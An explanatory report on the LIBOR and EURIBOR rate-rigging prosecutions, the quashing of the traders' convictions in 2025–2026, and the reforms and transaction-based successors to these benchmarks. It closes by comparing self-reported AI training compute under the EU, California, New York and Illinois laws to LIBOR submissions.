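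The trial judge, Cooke, prevented the jury from properly considering this defence. He directed jurors that a submission was not a genuine assessment if the submitter had taken any account of trading advantage, even if the submitter would have sent in the same figure anyway. Since Hayes admitted making the requests, the only real question left was whether he had been dishonest. Cooke had also described a proper submission as "honest" nine times, so jurors may have thought that breaking the rule already made Hayes dishonest. Hayes's lawyers had asked for extensive changes to a draft of these directions, but Cooke accepted only a trivial one.

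The Court of Appeal approved this approach in Hayes's first appeal in 2015 and again in later cases. In December 2021 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body that can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, provisionally decided not to refer his conviction. The American ruling on Connolly and Black came out the next month. HSF Kramer's *UK Supreme Court quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR convictions* (2025) explains that this ruling led the Commission to refer Hayes's case in July 2023 and that of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, in October.

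The Court of Appeal dismissed both men's appeals in 2024. It said five of its earlier decisions had treated Hayes's argument about the jury as wrong. But it certified that the cases raised a point of law of general public importance, and without that certificate the Supreme Court could not have heard them.

### When is an opinion false?

On 23 July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously quashed both men's convictions. Leggatt began by explaining that an interest rate is only a number, which can be false only if someone presents it as something it is not. A submitter who sent in 3.12% was implying that, in his opinion, his bank could borrow at that rate. The submission was false if he did not hold that opinion.

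In a criminal trial, the jury decides questions of fact, including what someone believed. Jurors might well infer from a trader's request that the submitter had not believed the figure he then sent, but a motive to lie does not prove that he lied. Cooke had decided the question for the jury by telling them that, as a matter of law, a submission made with trading profits in mind could not be genuine.

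The Supreme Court also had to decide whether there was a range at all. In 2024 the Court of Appeal had imagined a bank with offers of loans at rates from 2.50% to 2.53%. The bank would accept the lowest rate, so 2.50% would be the only right answer. Leggatt agreed, but pointed out that submitters were seldom in this position. Normally nobody had made the bank an offer, and the submitter was guessing what lenders would have asked. If his best guess was somewhere between 2.50% and 2.53%, he had no reason to assume the bank would have got the lowest rate.

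An invented example shows how the tests differ. A submitter believes his bank would pay between 3.10% and 3.13% to borrow dollars for three months, and considers every figure in that range equally likely. On his own he would submit 3.12%, but a trader asks him for a high figure.

| What the submitter does | Cooke's direction, 2015 | American test, 2022 | UK Supreme Court's test, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
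| Considers the request but still submits 3.12% | Not genuine | Not false | Not false |
| Submits 3.13%, inside his honest range | Not genuine | Not false | Not false, if the jury accepts that he thought it as good an estimate as any |
| Submits 3.16%, outside his honest range | Not genuine | Not false, because the bank could have borrowed at 3.16% by overpaying | False |

In English law, the relevant range is the range of rates the submitter himself thought the bank might pay. If he had been confident that the bank would pay 3.11%, a submission of 3.13% would have been false, even if other experienced bankers would have found it reasonable.

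Prosecutors therefore need evidence of what the submitter thought, which he sometimes wrote down. In March 2006 the Barclays submitter told a trader that he was going for 4.90% but should have been posting 4.91%. An English jury could treat that message as an admission that 4.90% was not his opinion. Under the American test it would prove very little, because Barclays might well have found a lender at 4.90%. Most requests are harder to interpret, since a trader who asks for a high figure could be hoping for 3.13% or 3.16%.

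Leggatt wrote that there had been "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted each man. Much of the evidence against Hayes came from his own interviews. But the court could not say that a jury would have been bound to convict, so the verdicts were unsafe.

### Improper, but not necessarily false

In Palombo's case the court also considered whether a submitter could let his bank's profits guide his choice within an honest range. The prosecution and defence had agreed at trial that EURIBOR's code of conduct was a contract under Belgian law. The code's main author, Nikolaus Bömcke, testified that if two rates were equally appropriate, a bank could submit whichever suited it. He and his colleagues had expected the views of many banks to balance out.

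The British courts refused to interpret the code by what its drafters remembered intending, and Leggatt agreed that it prohibited submitters from choosing among defensible rates for an ulterior reason. He compared the submitter to a teacher who thinks an essay deserves between 75 and 80 marks and awards 80 because the parents have promised a reward. The teacher might sincerely defend 80 as a fair mark, but nobody would accept the reward as a reason for choosing it. Users trust a benchmark only if they think the banks are reporting their view of the market. Leggatt added that LIBOR's rules would prohibit the same conduct if they were legally binding, but he did not decide whether they were.

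Bömcke's argument also has a practical weakness, since traders who asked other banks for help were trying to keep the submissions from balancing out.

But a breach of the code was a breach of contract by Barclays and did not prove that Palombo had conspired to make false statements. Prosecutors did not claim that he had even read the code. The judge at his trial also told the jury that taking commercial interests into account had always been contrary to the law of England and Wales. Jurors would naturally have understood this to mean criminal law, but the judge was applying Belgian contract law.

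Leggatt doubted that the SFO could have charged the traders simply with breaking the rules, though he did not need to decide. Traders are employed to make profits at the expense of whoever takes the other side, which is lawful, and breaking a contract is not normally a crime. On this view, a submitter who chose between two honestly held estimates out of self-interest could lose his job, or his bank could lose its place on the panel, but he had not committed fraud.

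### The convictions quashed in October 2026

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) decided not to retry Hayes and Palombo, partly because both had already served prison sentences. It then reviewed the other seven convictions. In an August 2025 update to its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025), the SFO accepted that the same error might have affected the jury convictions of five former Barclays employees.

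All five applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission that month, and it referred their cases in January 2026. The Commission had found nothing to distinguish them from those of Hayes and Palombo, according to its *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders' convictions are quashed* (2026). ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) reports that the men's lawyers argued that the juries had received almost identical instructions. The SFO did not oppose the appeals, and the Court of Appeal quashed all five convictions on 7 October 2026. Two days later it also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader, which the SFO had defended.

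| Defendant | Employer | Benchmark | Prison sentence | Conviction quashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Hayes | UBS, Citigroup | Yen LIBOR | 11 years, after appeal | 23 July 2025 |
| Carlo Palombo | Barclays | EURIBOR | 4 years | 23 July 2025 |
| Jay Merchant, Jonathan Mathew, Alex Pabon | Barclays | Dollar LIBOR | From 2 to 6½ years | 7 October 2026 |
| Philippe Moryoussef | Barclays | EURIBOR | 8 years | 7 October 2026 |
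| Colin Bermingham | Barclays | EURIBOR | 5 years | 7 October 2026 |
| Christian Bittar | Deutsche Bank | EURIBOR | 5 years 4 months | 9 October 2026 |
| Peter Johnson | Barclays | Dollar LIBOR | 4 years | No |

The court announced both results without explaining them. Lord Justice Edis promised full reasons later for the five (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Former City traders' fraud convictions overturned*) and for Bittar.

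The reasons matter most in Bittar's case, because he had pleaded guilty, so no judge had misdirected a jury. According to Harris-Davison (2026), in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, he argued that he had entered his plea on the wrong legal basis. The timing supports him. Bittar had led the defendants' argument that the EURIBOR code let banks consider their own interests. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in January 2018, and he pleaded guilty in March. By then he could expect a judge to tell the jury that his main defence was wrong in law.

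That leaves Peter Johnson, a former Barclays submitter, whose guilty plea in October 2014 produced the first British conviction for a LIBOR offence, according to CIR Magazine's *LIBOR investigation drawn to a close*. The Serious Fraud Office called his conviction safe in August 2025 and did not mention any change in its update of 9 October 2026. It had also called Bittar's conviction safe, so its opinion is weak evidence. But Johnson pleaded guilty two months before Cooke first ruled on what a submitter could take into account, so he would find it harder to argue that a mistaken ruling had left him without a defence.

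### Were the traders scapegoats?

The strongest criticism of the prosecutions comes from the defendants and their lawyers, who have an obvious interest. Hickman & Rose, the solicitors for Merchant, Mathew and Moryoussef, called them victims of "unfair prosecutions". Tom Bushnell, a partner at the firm, said after the October ruling that the SFO had repeatedly failed to ensure fair trials. Hayes said the quashing of Bittar's conviction was a big step towards correcting "all the injustices" in the cases.

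The Supreme Court's judgment supports part of this. Leggatt criticised the SFO's charges for confusing a motive for lying with a lie, and called their description of the intended harm "hopelessly vague". But the trial judge misdirected Hayes's jury, and the Court of Appeal declined for almost a decade to correct him.

City AM's *SFO faces a crisis of confidence as old sins haunt Ephgrave's tenure* points out that the Supreme Court did not say that Hayes and Palombo were innocent. The SFO has repeatedly quoted the "ample evidence" remark in its own defence. But the remark is only about what a jury could have decided in these two cases. It does not establish that the two men were guilty, and it does not cover the other six whose convictions the courts have quashed. Neither Hayes nor Palombo will be retried, so no jury will hear the evidence against them under the correct test.

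The regulators' findings only partly fill this gap. The CFTC found that the broker ICAP had spread false yen rates to help Hayes, which goes beyond choosing between honest estimates. But that finding was part of a settlement with ICAP as a company, and a jury acquitted every broker the SFO accused of conspiring with Hayes.

The traders have a better case that prosecutors singled them out. The SFO's charges in all its LIBOR and EURIBOR prosecutions took the same general form, alleging false submissions for a trading advantage. Nobody stood trial in Britain for lowballing, although managers had ordered it and the evidence of falsehood was often clearer. For example, the "patently false rates" in the Barclays submitter's email of December 2007 would be hard to defend as choices within an honest range.

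There may have been a legal reason for the difference. Conspiracy to defraud requires an intention to cause someone a loss. A trader meets that test if he knows that his profit will be someone else's loss. Managers who ordered lowballing mainly wanted to protect the bank's reputation, and at Barclays the lower submissions often left the fixing unchanged. A jury might have accepted that the figures were false and still doubted that the managers had agreed to cheat anyone.

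The Serious Fraud Office misleadingly described the nine people it convicted as "senior bankers". Moryoussef was a senior trader, but Leggatt calls Palombo a junior one, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission describes Mathew as a submitter and junior trader. None of the three Barclays leaders who announced their resignations in 2012 was among the 20 people prosecuted.

Johnson was the Barclays submitter who, in a recording the BBC broadcast in 2017, objected to an order to lower the bank's figures. No British jury ever considered that order. Johnson was convicted for helping the bank's traders, and his is the only one of the nine convictions that the courts have not quashed.

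## Did tying the rate to real transactions solve the problem?

After 2012, regulators tried to tie LIBOR to real borrowing. A court can check the record of a loan far more easily than a submitter's belief about what a loan would have cost, but the change worked only where banks borrowed often enough. For many of LIBOR's loan lengths they did not, so submitters still had to estimate. The last LIBOR panel closed in June 2023. Most users moved to overnight rates, which central banks calculate from large numbers of trades and which contain little or none of the bank credit risk in LIBOR. EURIBOR survived, but a formula replaced its submitters' judgement.

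### The Wheatley repairs

Martin Wheatley, soon to become the first head of the FCA, led the British government's review of LIBOR. In his final report, published by HM Treasury in September 2012, he decided against replacing the rate. He thought a sudden switch could destabilise markets and set off lawsuits over existing contracts, and he saw no sign that users were abandoning LIBOR. Most contracts also lacked a workable substitute. If LIBOR was not published, the parties typically had to ask a few banks for quotes, often the panel banks themselves.

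Wheatley proposed a ten-point plan instead, and the government accepted his recommendations in full, as HM Treasury announced. These were the main changes.

| Change | Weakness it addressed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate both submitting to LIBOR and running it | The FSA had no specific rules for either | In force from April 2013 |
| Create a specific criminal offence | The FSA could not prosecute LIBOR manipulation itself | Parliament legislated in 2012 |
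| Find a new administrator | The BBA's members included the banks it was supposed to check | ICE Benchmark Administration took over in February 2014 |
| Drop little-used currencies and loan lengths | Banks submitted rates for loans they hardly ever took | 150 daily rates became 35 |
| Wait three months before publishing each bank's submissions | A high figure made a bank look weak the same day | Adopted, and later without the banks' names |
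| Make banks keep records of loans and hire outside auditors | Nobody routinely compared submissions with loans | A code of conduct from July 2013 |

Regulation made it clear who was responsible for a bank's submissions. Before it, three managers at Barclays had each denied that controls were their job. Afterwards, each bank had to put a manager in charge of submissions, and the regulator had to approve that manager and could fine or ban them.

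The criminal offence was more contentious because some respondents to the review disliked attaching criminal penalties to a matter of judgement. Wheatley proposed it anyway because he thought that anyone who manipulated LIBOR would probably know it was dishonest, and that civil penalties might not deter them. But the offence required a false or misleading statement, so it could not settle when an estimate is false.

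He also spotted a gap in the European Union's draft civil rules. If regulators had to show that a false submission affected the benchmark, they could not punish a bank whose figure the calculation discarded. That would have excused much of the lowballing at Barclays.

Cutting the number of rates did little harm to users. In the data Wheatley collected on swaps and floating-rate notes, three-month dollar LIBOR alone accounted for 53% of use, and the share for each of the five currencies he wanted to drop rounded to zero. His full plan would have left 20 rates. The 35 that remained in 2018 included rates for loan lengths, such as one week and two months, that he had wanted the BBA to reconsider.

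Delaying the publication of banks' submissions removed much of the embarrassment of a high one and stopped traders from using the previous day's figures to work out how far their own bank could move the fixing. But it also prevented outsiders from repeating the Wall Street Journal's 2008 comparison while a problem was still happening, and once the administrator stopped naming the banks, they could not repeat it at all. According to ICE Benchmark Administration's *ICE LIBOR Evolution* (2018), a team of analysts now examined submissions and trading with purpose-built software. Users had to trust this private check, although outsiders had been the first to raise the alarm about lowballing.

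### Loans first, judgement last

Wheatley kept the BBA's question about the rate at which a bank could borrow, but ranked the evidence for answering it. Banks were to give most weight to their own transactions, then to other firms' transactions, then to quotes. They were to use expert judgement, meaning the submitter's own estimate, only where they had no transaction data. He took most of this from the terms the CFTC had imposed on Barclays in June 2012.

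The new administrator turned the ranking into a fixed procedure with three levels. ICE Benchmark Administration's *USD LIBOR® Methodology* sets it out for dollars:

- **Level 1, transactions.** The bank averages the rates on its own unsecured borrowing since the previous day's submission. Larger loans count for more, as do loans closer to 11 a.m. The bank needs at least two loans from different lenders, each of $10 million or more.
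- **Level 2, figures derived from transactions.** The bank adjusts the rates on its earlier loans for later market movements, or works out a rate from its loans of longer and shorter lengths.
- **Level 3, expert judgement.** The bank estimates what it would pay, using a procedure it has agreed with the administrator.

Suppose a bank borrows $50 million at 3.10% and $150 million at 3.14% for three months, at about the same time of day. Its Level 1 submission is 3.13%, because the second loan counts three times as much as the first. If it has no three-month loans but has borrowed for one month at 3.00% and for six months at 3.30%, a straight line between those points gives a Level 2 submission of 3.12%. In both cases the submitter cannot choose the number, so a trader has no reason to ask for a different one.

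To find enough loans, the administrator had to change LIBOR from a measure of what banks paid to borrow from one another to a measure of what they paid to borrow from large lenders in general. It began counting loans from insurers, investment funds, central banks and companies as well as from other banks, and it treated any loan of 80 to 100 days as a three-month loan.

### Fifteen loans in a year

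On 27 July 2017 the FCA's chief executive explained that better rules could not save the rate because banks made too few transactions to base it on (Bailey, 2017, *The future of LIBOR*). For one combination of currency and loan length, about a dozen banks submitted figures every business day, but in all of 2016 they made only 15 transactions between them that were large enough to qualify.

A dozen banks submitting on about 250 days a year produce about 3,000 figures, or 200 for each of the year's 15 transactions. Each Level 1 submission required at least two transactions, so those 15 could have supported seven submissions at most.

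Bailey called this an extreme example, and banks borrowed more in the main currencies. But he said that large banks were generally taking relatively few loans of three, six or twelve months, and that panel banks used expert judgement to form "many" of their submissions, though he gave no overall percentage. Such loans were scarce because, after the 2008 crisis, banks borrowed less from one another without collateral, and more against collateral and from other kinds of lender.

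By 2017, Bailey had no evidence of further wrongdoing, but honest submitters often had no loans to report or for auditors to check. At Barclays, by contrast, comparing the bank's submissions with its own loans would have exposed the lowballing.

The panel banks wanted to leave because they were uncomfortable submitting estimates that they could not test against real borrowing. Fines and prosecutions over earlier estimates must have added to their reluctance. Bailey and his colleagues feared that one departure would lead to others, so they had spent years persuading the banks to stay. The FCA could compel a bank to submit, but European law limited how long it could do so.

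Bailey therefore asked the banks to keep submitting rates voluntarily until the end of 2021, and said the FCA would no longer persuade or compel them to do so after that date. He wanted a deadline because users would otherwise assume LIBOR would last forever. In Switzerland, serious work on replacing another rate had begun only when the authorities announced its end date.

The three-level method arrived too late to change this. According to Intercontinental Exchange's *Transition of LIBOR Panel Banks to the Waterfall Methodology* (2019), all 20 panel banks tested it in the autumn of 2017 and finished adopting it by 1 April 2019. That was 20 months after Bailey's speech.

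### The overnight replacements

By then, committees of market participants had chosen successors to LIBOR for the two largest currencies. They chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) for dollars and, for sterling, the Sterling Overnight Index Average (SONIA), an existing rate that the Bank of England was reforming.

| | Three-month dollar LIBOR | SOFR | SONIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | ICE Benchmark Administration | New York Fed | Bank of England |
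| Length of loan | Three months | Overnight | Overnight |
| Collateral | None | US Treasury securities | None |
| Evidence | Banks' submissions | Trades | Trades |

The central banks collect the data on these trades themselves. No submitter exercises judgement, and no one has to decide which banks belong on a panel.

The LIBOR panels for sterling, euros, yen and Swiss francs made their last submissions on 31 December 2021, and the dollar panel made its last on 30 June 2023. Some old contracts were too hard to rewrite in time, so the FCA required the administrator to keep publishing one-, three- and six-month dollar rates without a panel, as ICMA's *Key statements and publications* records. This "synthetic" LIBOR ended in September 2024.

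The synthetic three-month rate was a forward-looking version of SOFR plus a fixed 26.161 basis points. Bailey had mentioned this kind of formula in 2017. The fixed part was the median gap between LIBOR and SOFR over the five years to March 2021, a period that began long after the worst lowballing. It gave old contracts a reasonable average payment for bank credit risk, but that payment could no longer rise when banks got into trouble.

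### What lenders lost

Banks had originally wanted a loan rate that rose with their own funding costs. Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion at a margin over SOFR, and funds the loans by borrowing for three months at 0.26 percentage points above SOFR. In a banking crisis, its lenders demand 1.26 points. The bank has to pay the extra point itself, which costs it $25 million a quarter, whereas its customers would have paid it if the loans had used an accurate LIBOR. SOFR may even fall in a crisis, as Treasury yields can.

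SONIA is based on unsecured loans, but a lender who expects repayment the next morning takes much less risk than one who waits three months.

Bailey did not think most users would miss the credit risk. People who trade swaps mostly want to bet on interest rates or protect themselves against changes in them, and don't want the health of banks to affect the result. He also saw no benefit to a company or homeowner in paying more because banks had become riskier. He accepted that a prudent bank might still want its income to match its costs, but fewer banks now funded themselves with the kind of loan that LIBOR described.

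His argument is strong for swaps, which made up most of the contracts. It is weaker for a bank that has promised customers credit at a fixed margin over SOFR, because those customers may all draw on that credit in a crisis, when the bank's own borrowing is most expensive.

Borrowers also lost the convenience of knowing at the start of a quarter how much interest they would owe at the end, as they did with LIBOR. If the contract compounds an overnight rate, they find out only as the quarter goes by. But a trader who distorts one day's overnight rate affects about one-ninetieth of the quarter's interest, whereas a false LIBOR fixing could affect all of it.

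### Real trades can mislead too

Traders can still manipulate a rate based on transactions, as a Barclays euro trader's scheme showed in March 2007. But they usually lose money on the trades they use to distort it, whereas submitting a false estimate costs nothing.

In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) examine how much weight an administrator should give each trade when the traders profit from the result. In a 2014 version of the paper, they found that a good benchmark gives almost no weight to small trades, because they are cheap to distort. They also found that the best design usually tolerates some manipulation, even when the administrator could prevent all of it, because a rule that ignores every suspect trade also throws away information about the market.

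An invented example shows why transaction size matters. Nineteen banks each borrow $100 million for three months at 3.12%. A twentieth bank, which has $10 billion of contracts that gain from a high benchmark rate, borrows $1 million for the same period at 3.32%. Overpaying by 20 basis points costs it $500.

| Method | Rise in the benchmark, basis points | Bank's gain on its contracts |
|---|---|---|
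| Every loan counts equally | 1 | $250,000 |
| Loans count in proportion to their size | 0.01 | about $2,600 |

Ignoring small loans and counting all large ones equally prevents a single huge loan from dominating the rate. This works if the administrator can tell when one borrower has split a loan into pieces. If not, a bank could divide a $1 billion loan into ten loans of $100 million and get ten times the influence. According to the 2014 version of *Robust benchmark design*, the volume-weighted average is the best simple weighted average when nobody can detect or deter splitting. It counts each trade in proportion to its size, so a bank gains no influence by splitting a loan.

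Even with volume weighting, the bank in the example made about five times what it spent. Its $10 billion of contracts was about five times the $1.9 billion of loans in the benchmark, and this is no coincidence. If the loans and the contracts cover the same period, then

gain ÷ cost = bank's exposure to the benchmark ÷ total value of loans in the benchmark

Leaving aside fines and the risk of getting caught, manipulation pays whenever a bank has more money tied to the benchmark than the whole market lends in a day, regardless of the size of the distorted loan or of the distortion. In a thin market, many banks would have that much at stake. SOFR covers more than $1 trillion of loans a day, so by this rough estimate a bank with $10 billion at stake would recover less than a cent for each dollar it spent on manipulation.

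Economists disagree about weighting by volume. Jarrow and Li (2022) model a large trader whose trades change both the prices and their weights. In their model, volume weighting encourages manipulation and makes the benchmark harder to hedge against, while weighting prices equally discourages manipulation.

Whether tying the rate to real transactions solved the problem seems to depend on what makes manipulation costly. *Optimal Benchmark Design* (2025) separates a fixed cost of tampering with a price at all from a variable cost that grows with the size of the distortion. It recommends a median where fixed costs dominate and a mean where variable costs do, with more weight on the prices that cost more to distort. If both matter, the best benchmark is a trimmed mean that discards more prices as fixed costs become more important. If distorting a loan costs more in proportion to its size, the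 recommended mean is weighted by volume, which agrees with Duffie and Dworczak.

LIBOR's trimmed mean was therefore a defensible way to average prices. Its main fault was that banks could make up the figures they submitted.

### BSBY, a credit-sensitive rate from market data

Some American banks still wanted a rate that included their credit risk. In 2021 the data company Bloomberg launched one, the Bloomberg Short-Term Bank Yield Index (BSBY). Bloomberg calculated it from trades and firm quotes in banks' commercial paper, certificates of deposit, deposits and short-term bonds, rather than from submissions by a panel of banks.

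Tying the rate to real transactions solved the problem of invented figures, but not the shortage of trades. Gensler, who had moved from the CFTC to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, said in 2021 that BSBY had many of the same flaws as LIBOR. He objected that a far larger volume of contracts might depend on a small market that could dry up in a crisis. In 2023 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body of market regulators, gave a similar warning about credit-sensitive rates in general.

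The temptation to manipulate Bloomberg's BSBY index would have increased as its use grew, because new users would have added contracts without adding loans to the underlying market, raising the ratio of exposure to lending. Bloomberg stopped publishing the index in November 2024.

### How EURIBOR dropped expert judgement

The European Money Markets Institute (EMMI), which runs EURIBOR, proposed basing the rate entirely on transactions in 2016, but tests showed that it could not make the switch smoothly, according to A&O Shearman's *European Money Markets Institute Consults*. By 2019 EMMI had adopted a three-level method much like LIBOR's, with judgement as the last resort.

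EMMI then removed the last resort, the banks' expert judgement. Its *Consultation Paper on Enhancements to EURIBOR's Hybrid Methodology* (2023) defends that judgement as a good approximation of the banks' funding costs. EMMI objected to the expense, because each bank had to maintain its own model, several layers of control and independent reviews. It hoped that more banks would join the panel without this burden. Banks switched to the revised method one at a time from May 2024, and that October EMMI (2024) announced that none of them needed to provide expert judgement any longer.

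When a bank has too few suitable loans, its figure now comes from a formula:

today's figure = bank's previous figure + change in risk-free rates + change in credit risk

If a bank's last figure was 2.050%, and risk-free rates have since fallen by 1 basis point while the measure of credit risk has risen by half a basis point, its new figure is 2.045%. A submitter cannot shade this number, but it does not record an actual loan. The table, from EMMI's *Euribor® Transparency Indicators* (2026), shows how EURIBOR's figures were produced in January 2026.

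| Source of banks' figures | One week | One month | Three months | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous day's loans of that length | 63% | 31% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Loans of nearby lengths | 4% | 20% | 16% | 16% | 7% |
| An earlier figure, adjusted by formula | 33% | 49% | 68% | 66% | 73% |

At three months, only about one figure in seven came directly from the previous day's loans of that length. The share had been 13% in May 2024, according to EMMI's *Euribor® Transparency Indicators* (2024), so dropping judgement coincided with a small improvement at best. The loans of three months and nearby lengths used in the calculation in January 2026 totalled €6.2 billion, or roughly €300 million a day. Other banks supplied only 20% of that money.

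The formula can also build on its own results, because a bank's previous figure may itself have come from the formula. In the 2023 proposal, the measure of credit risk was the gap between EURIBOR and a risk-free rate, so past values of EURIBOR help determine its next value. If banks stopped lending to one another in a crisis, EURIBOR might be slow to reflect the rise in their borrowing costs. EMMI reports that the earlier version of the method held up during the pandemic and the interest-rate rises that followed, but the new formula has not yet been tested in a banking crisis like that of 2008.

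EMMI has had only modest success in attracting banks to the Euribor panel. The panel had 43 members in June 2012. Barclays left on 27 February 2026, according to EMMI's *Euribor Panel update* (2026), and EMMI's *Euribor Panel Banks' Adherence to the Code of Obligations of Panel Banks* (2026) lists 21 members in June 2026.

Supervision is much tighter than when the BBA ran LIBOR. Under the EU's Benchmarks Regulation, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises EMMI and national authorities supervise the panel banks, according to ESMA's *Euribor panel to include KBC Bank*. In January 2026 the EU narrowed the regulation to cover mainly benchmarks classed as critical or significant, and EURIBOR is still classed as critical.

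EMMI also checks past figures and publishes its corrections. Its *Euribor revision report* (2026) shows that errors in banks' figures affected 28% of fixings in the last quarter of 2024, by at most 1.6 basis points. None was large enough for EMMI to reissue a rate. An error of 1.6 basis points is larger than the changes Barclays traders often wanted.

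## How close is self-reported AI training compute to LIBOR?

An AI developer that states how much computing it used to train a model is in a similar position to a panel bank. The figure affects how others treat the developer, and the developer holds most of the evidence behind it. But the developer is reporting on training that actually happened, using real chips and electricity, whereas a panel bank often submitted a rate for a loan that nobody had made. A regulator could therefore check a compute figure far more thoroughly than most LIBOR submissions. Of the four laws compared here, only the European Union's requires developers to report when they cross a compute threshold, and none requires a routine independent check of the count.

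### Why laws count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that make it up, until the model predicts text well. Training takes more operations when the model is bigger or there is more text.

Lawmakers use the total as a rough guide to how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, includes a chart of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute generally predicted text better. Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can hear about a model before anyone uses it. Compute is expensive, so a threshold mostly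 spares small firms. A cloud company that rents out the chips may also be able to confirm how heavily a developer used them without seeing how the model works.

Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's performance, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute and more of the improvement now comes after the main training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage. Erben and colleagues still considered training compute the best measure available before a model's release.

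### What each law asks for

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The notice must include information showing that the model meets the threshold, which means an estimate of its training compute. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

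California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each frontier model, but the law does not require them to disclose how much compute they used. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

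New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on California's and New York's. From 2028, the Illinois law also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

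| Law | What the compute figure decides | Must the developer report it? | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether the law presumes a systemic risk | Yes, to the Commission | No routine audit of the count |
| California SB 53 | Which developers and models the law covers | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Which developers and models the law covers | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Which developers and models the law covers | No | Annual from 2028, on the safety framework |

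The Illinois audit would not provide the check on self-reported figures that LIBOR lacked. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements. It applies to developers who already accept that the law covers them, so it is not designed to test the compute count that decides coverage. Developers must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments every three months and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), but neither duty involves a compute figure.

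### Two ways to count

One way to estimate training compute starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To make a prediction from one token, the computer does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six. An invented model with 300 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens therefore needs

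6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose the developer ran 25,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation averaged 40%. The estimate is

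25,000 × 8,640,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8.64 × 10²⁵ operations

The two results differ by 4%. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both, because a large gap would be a reason to ask questions. LIBOR submissions had no second calculation that could be used to check them.

Both methods can go wrong. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters should be counted. In the hardware method, utilisation is the hardest number for outsiders to know, because they have to guess it while the developer can measure it from its own logs. If utilisation had averaged 50%, the same chips would have done 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time.

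EU guidelines from July 2025 accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and the developer must keep records of how it made the estimate, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That margin is wide, since 30% either side of 9 × 10²⁵ runs from 6.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.17 × 10²⁶. But the Commission set and published the margin, while the BBA never said how far a submission could reasonably be from a bank's true borrowing cost.

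The error also matters less than it did for LIBOR, where an error of half a basis point always changed what somebody owed. Every figure in that range is far above the EU's threshold, so the developer has the same duties whichever is right.

### What counts as training?

A developer with perfect logs still has to decide which operations to count. Suppose the invented developer also used another model to write training text for this one, which took 10% as many operations as the main run. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, then took another 5%.

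California's definition includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The EU Act's explanatory recital is broader, covering activities meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data.

| Work | Operations | Named in California's definition? | Covered by the EU recital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.00 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
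| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.45 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Writing practice text | 0.90 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **9.45 × 10²⁵** | **10.35 × 10²⁵** |

The broader count adds 15% to the main run and takes the total past 10²⁶. The choice of count makes no difference in the EU, where the threshold is much lower. In California, it could determine whether the developer has trained a frontier model, even though everyone agrees on what computation the chips performed. The BBA's question to panel banks was similarly ambiguous because it referred to "a reasonable market size" without defining one.

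Rules for counting compute also need to cover the smaller, cheaper models that a developer can produce from a large one, because producing them may take little extra compute. Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), reports that the EU guidelines count the original model's compute as well.

Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, and they list exceptions. They warn that no standard method works for every kind of model, and that any definition will need regular revision. They also say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

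By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature any changes to the state's definition. It has to consider how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. The BBA had no obligation to consider whether anyone else could verify LIBOR submissions.

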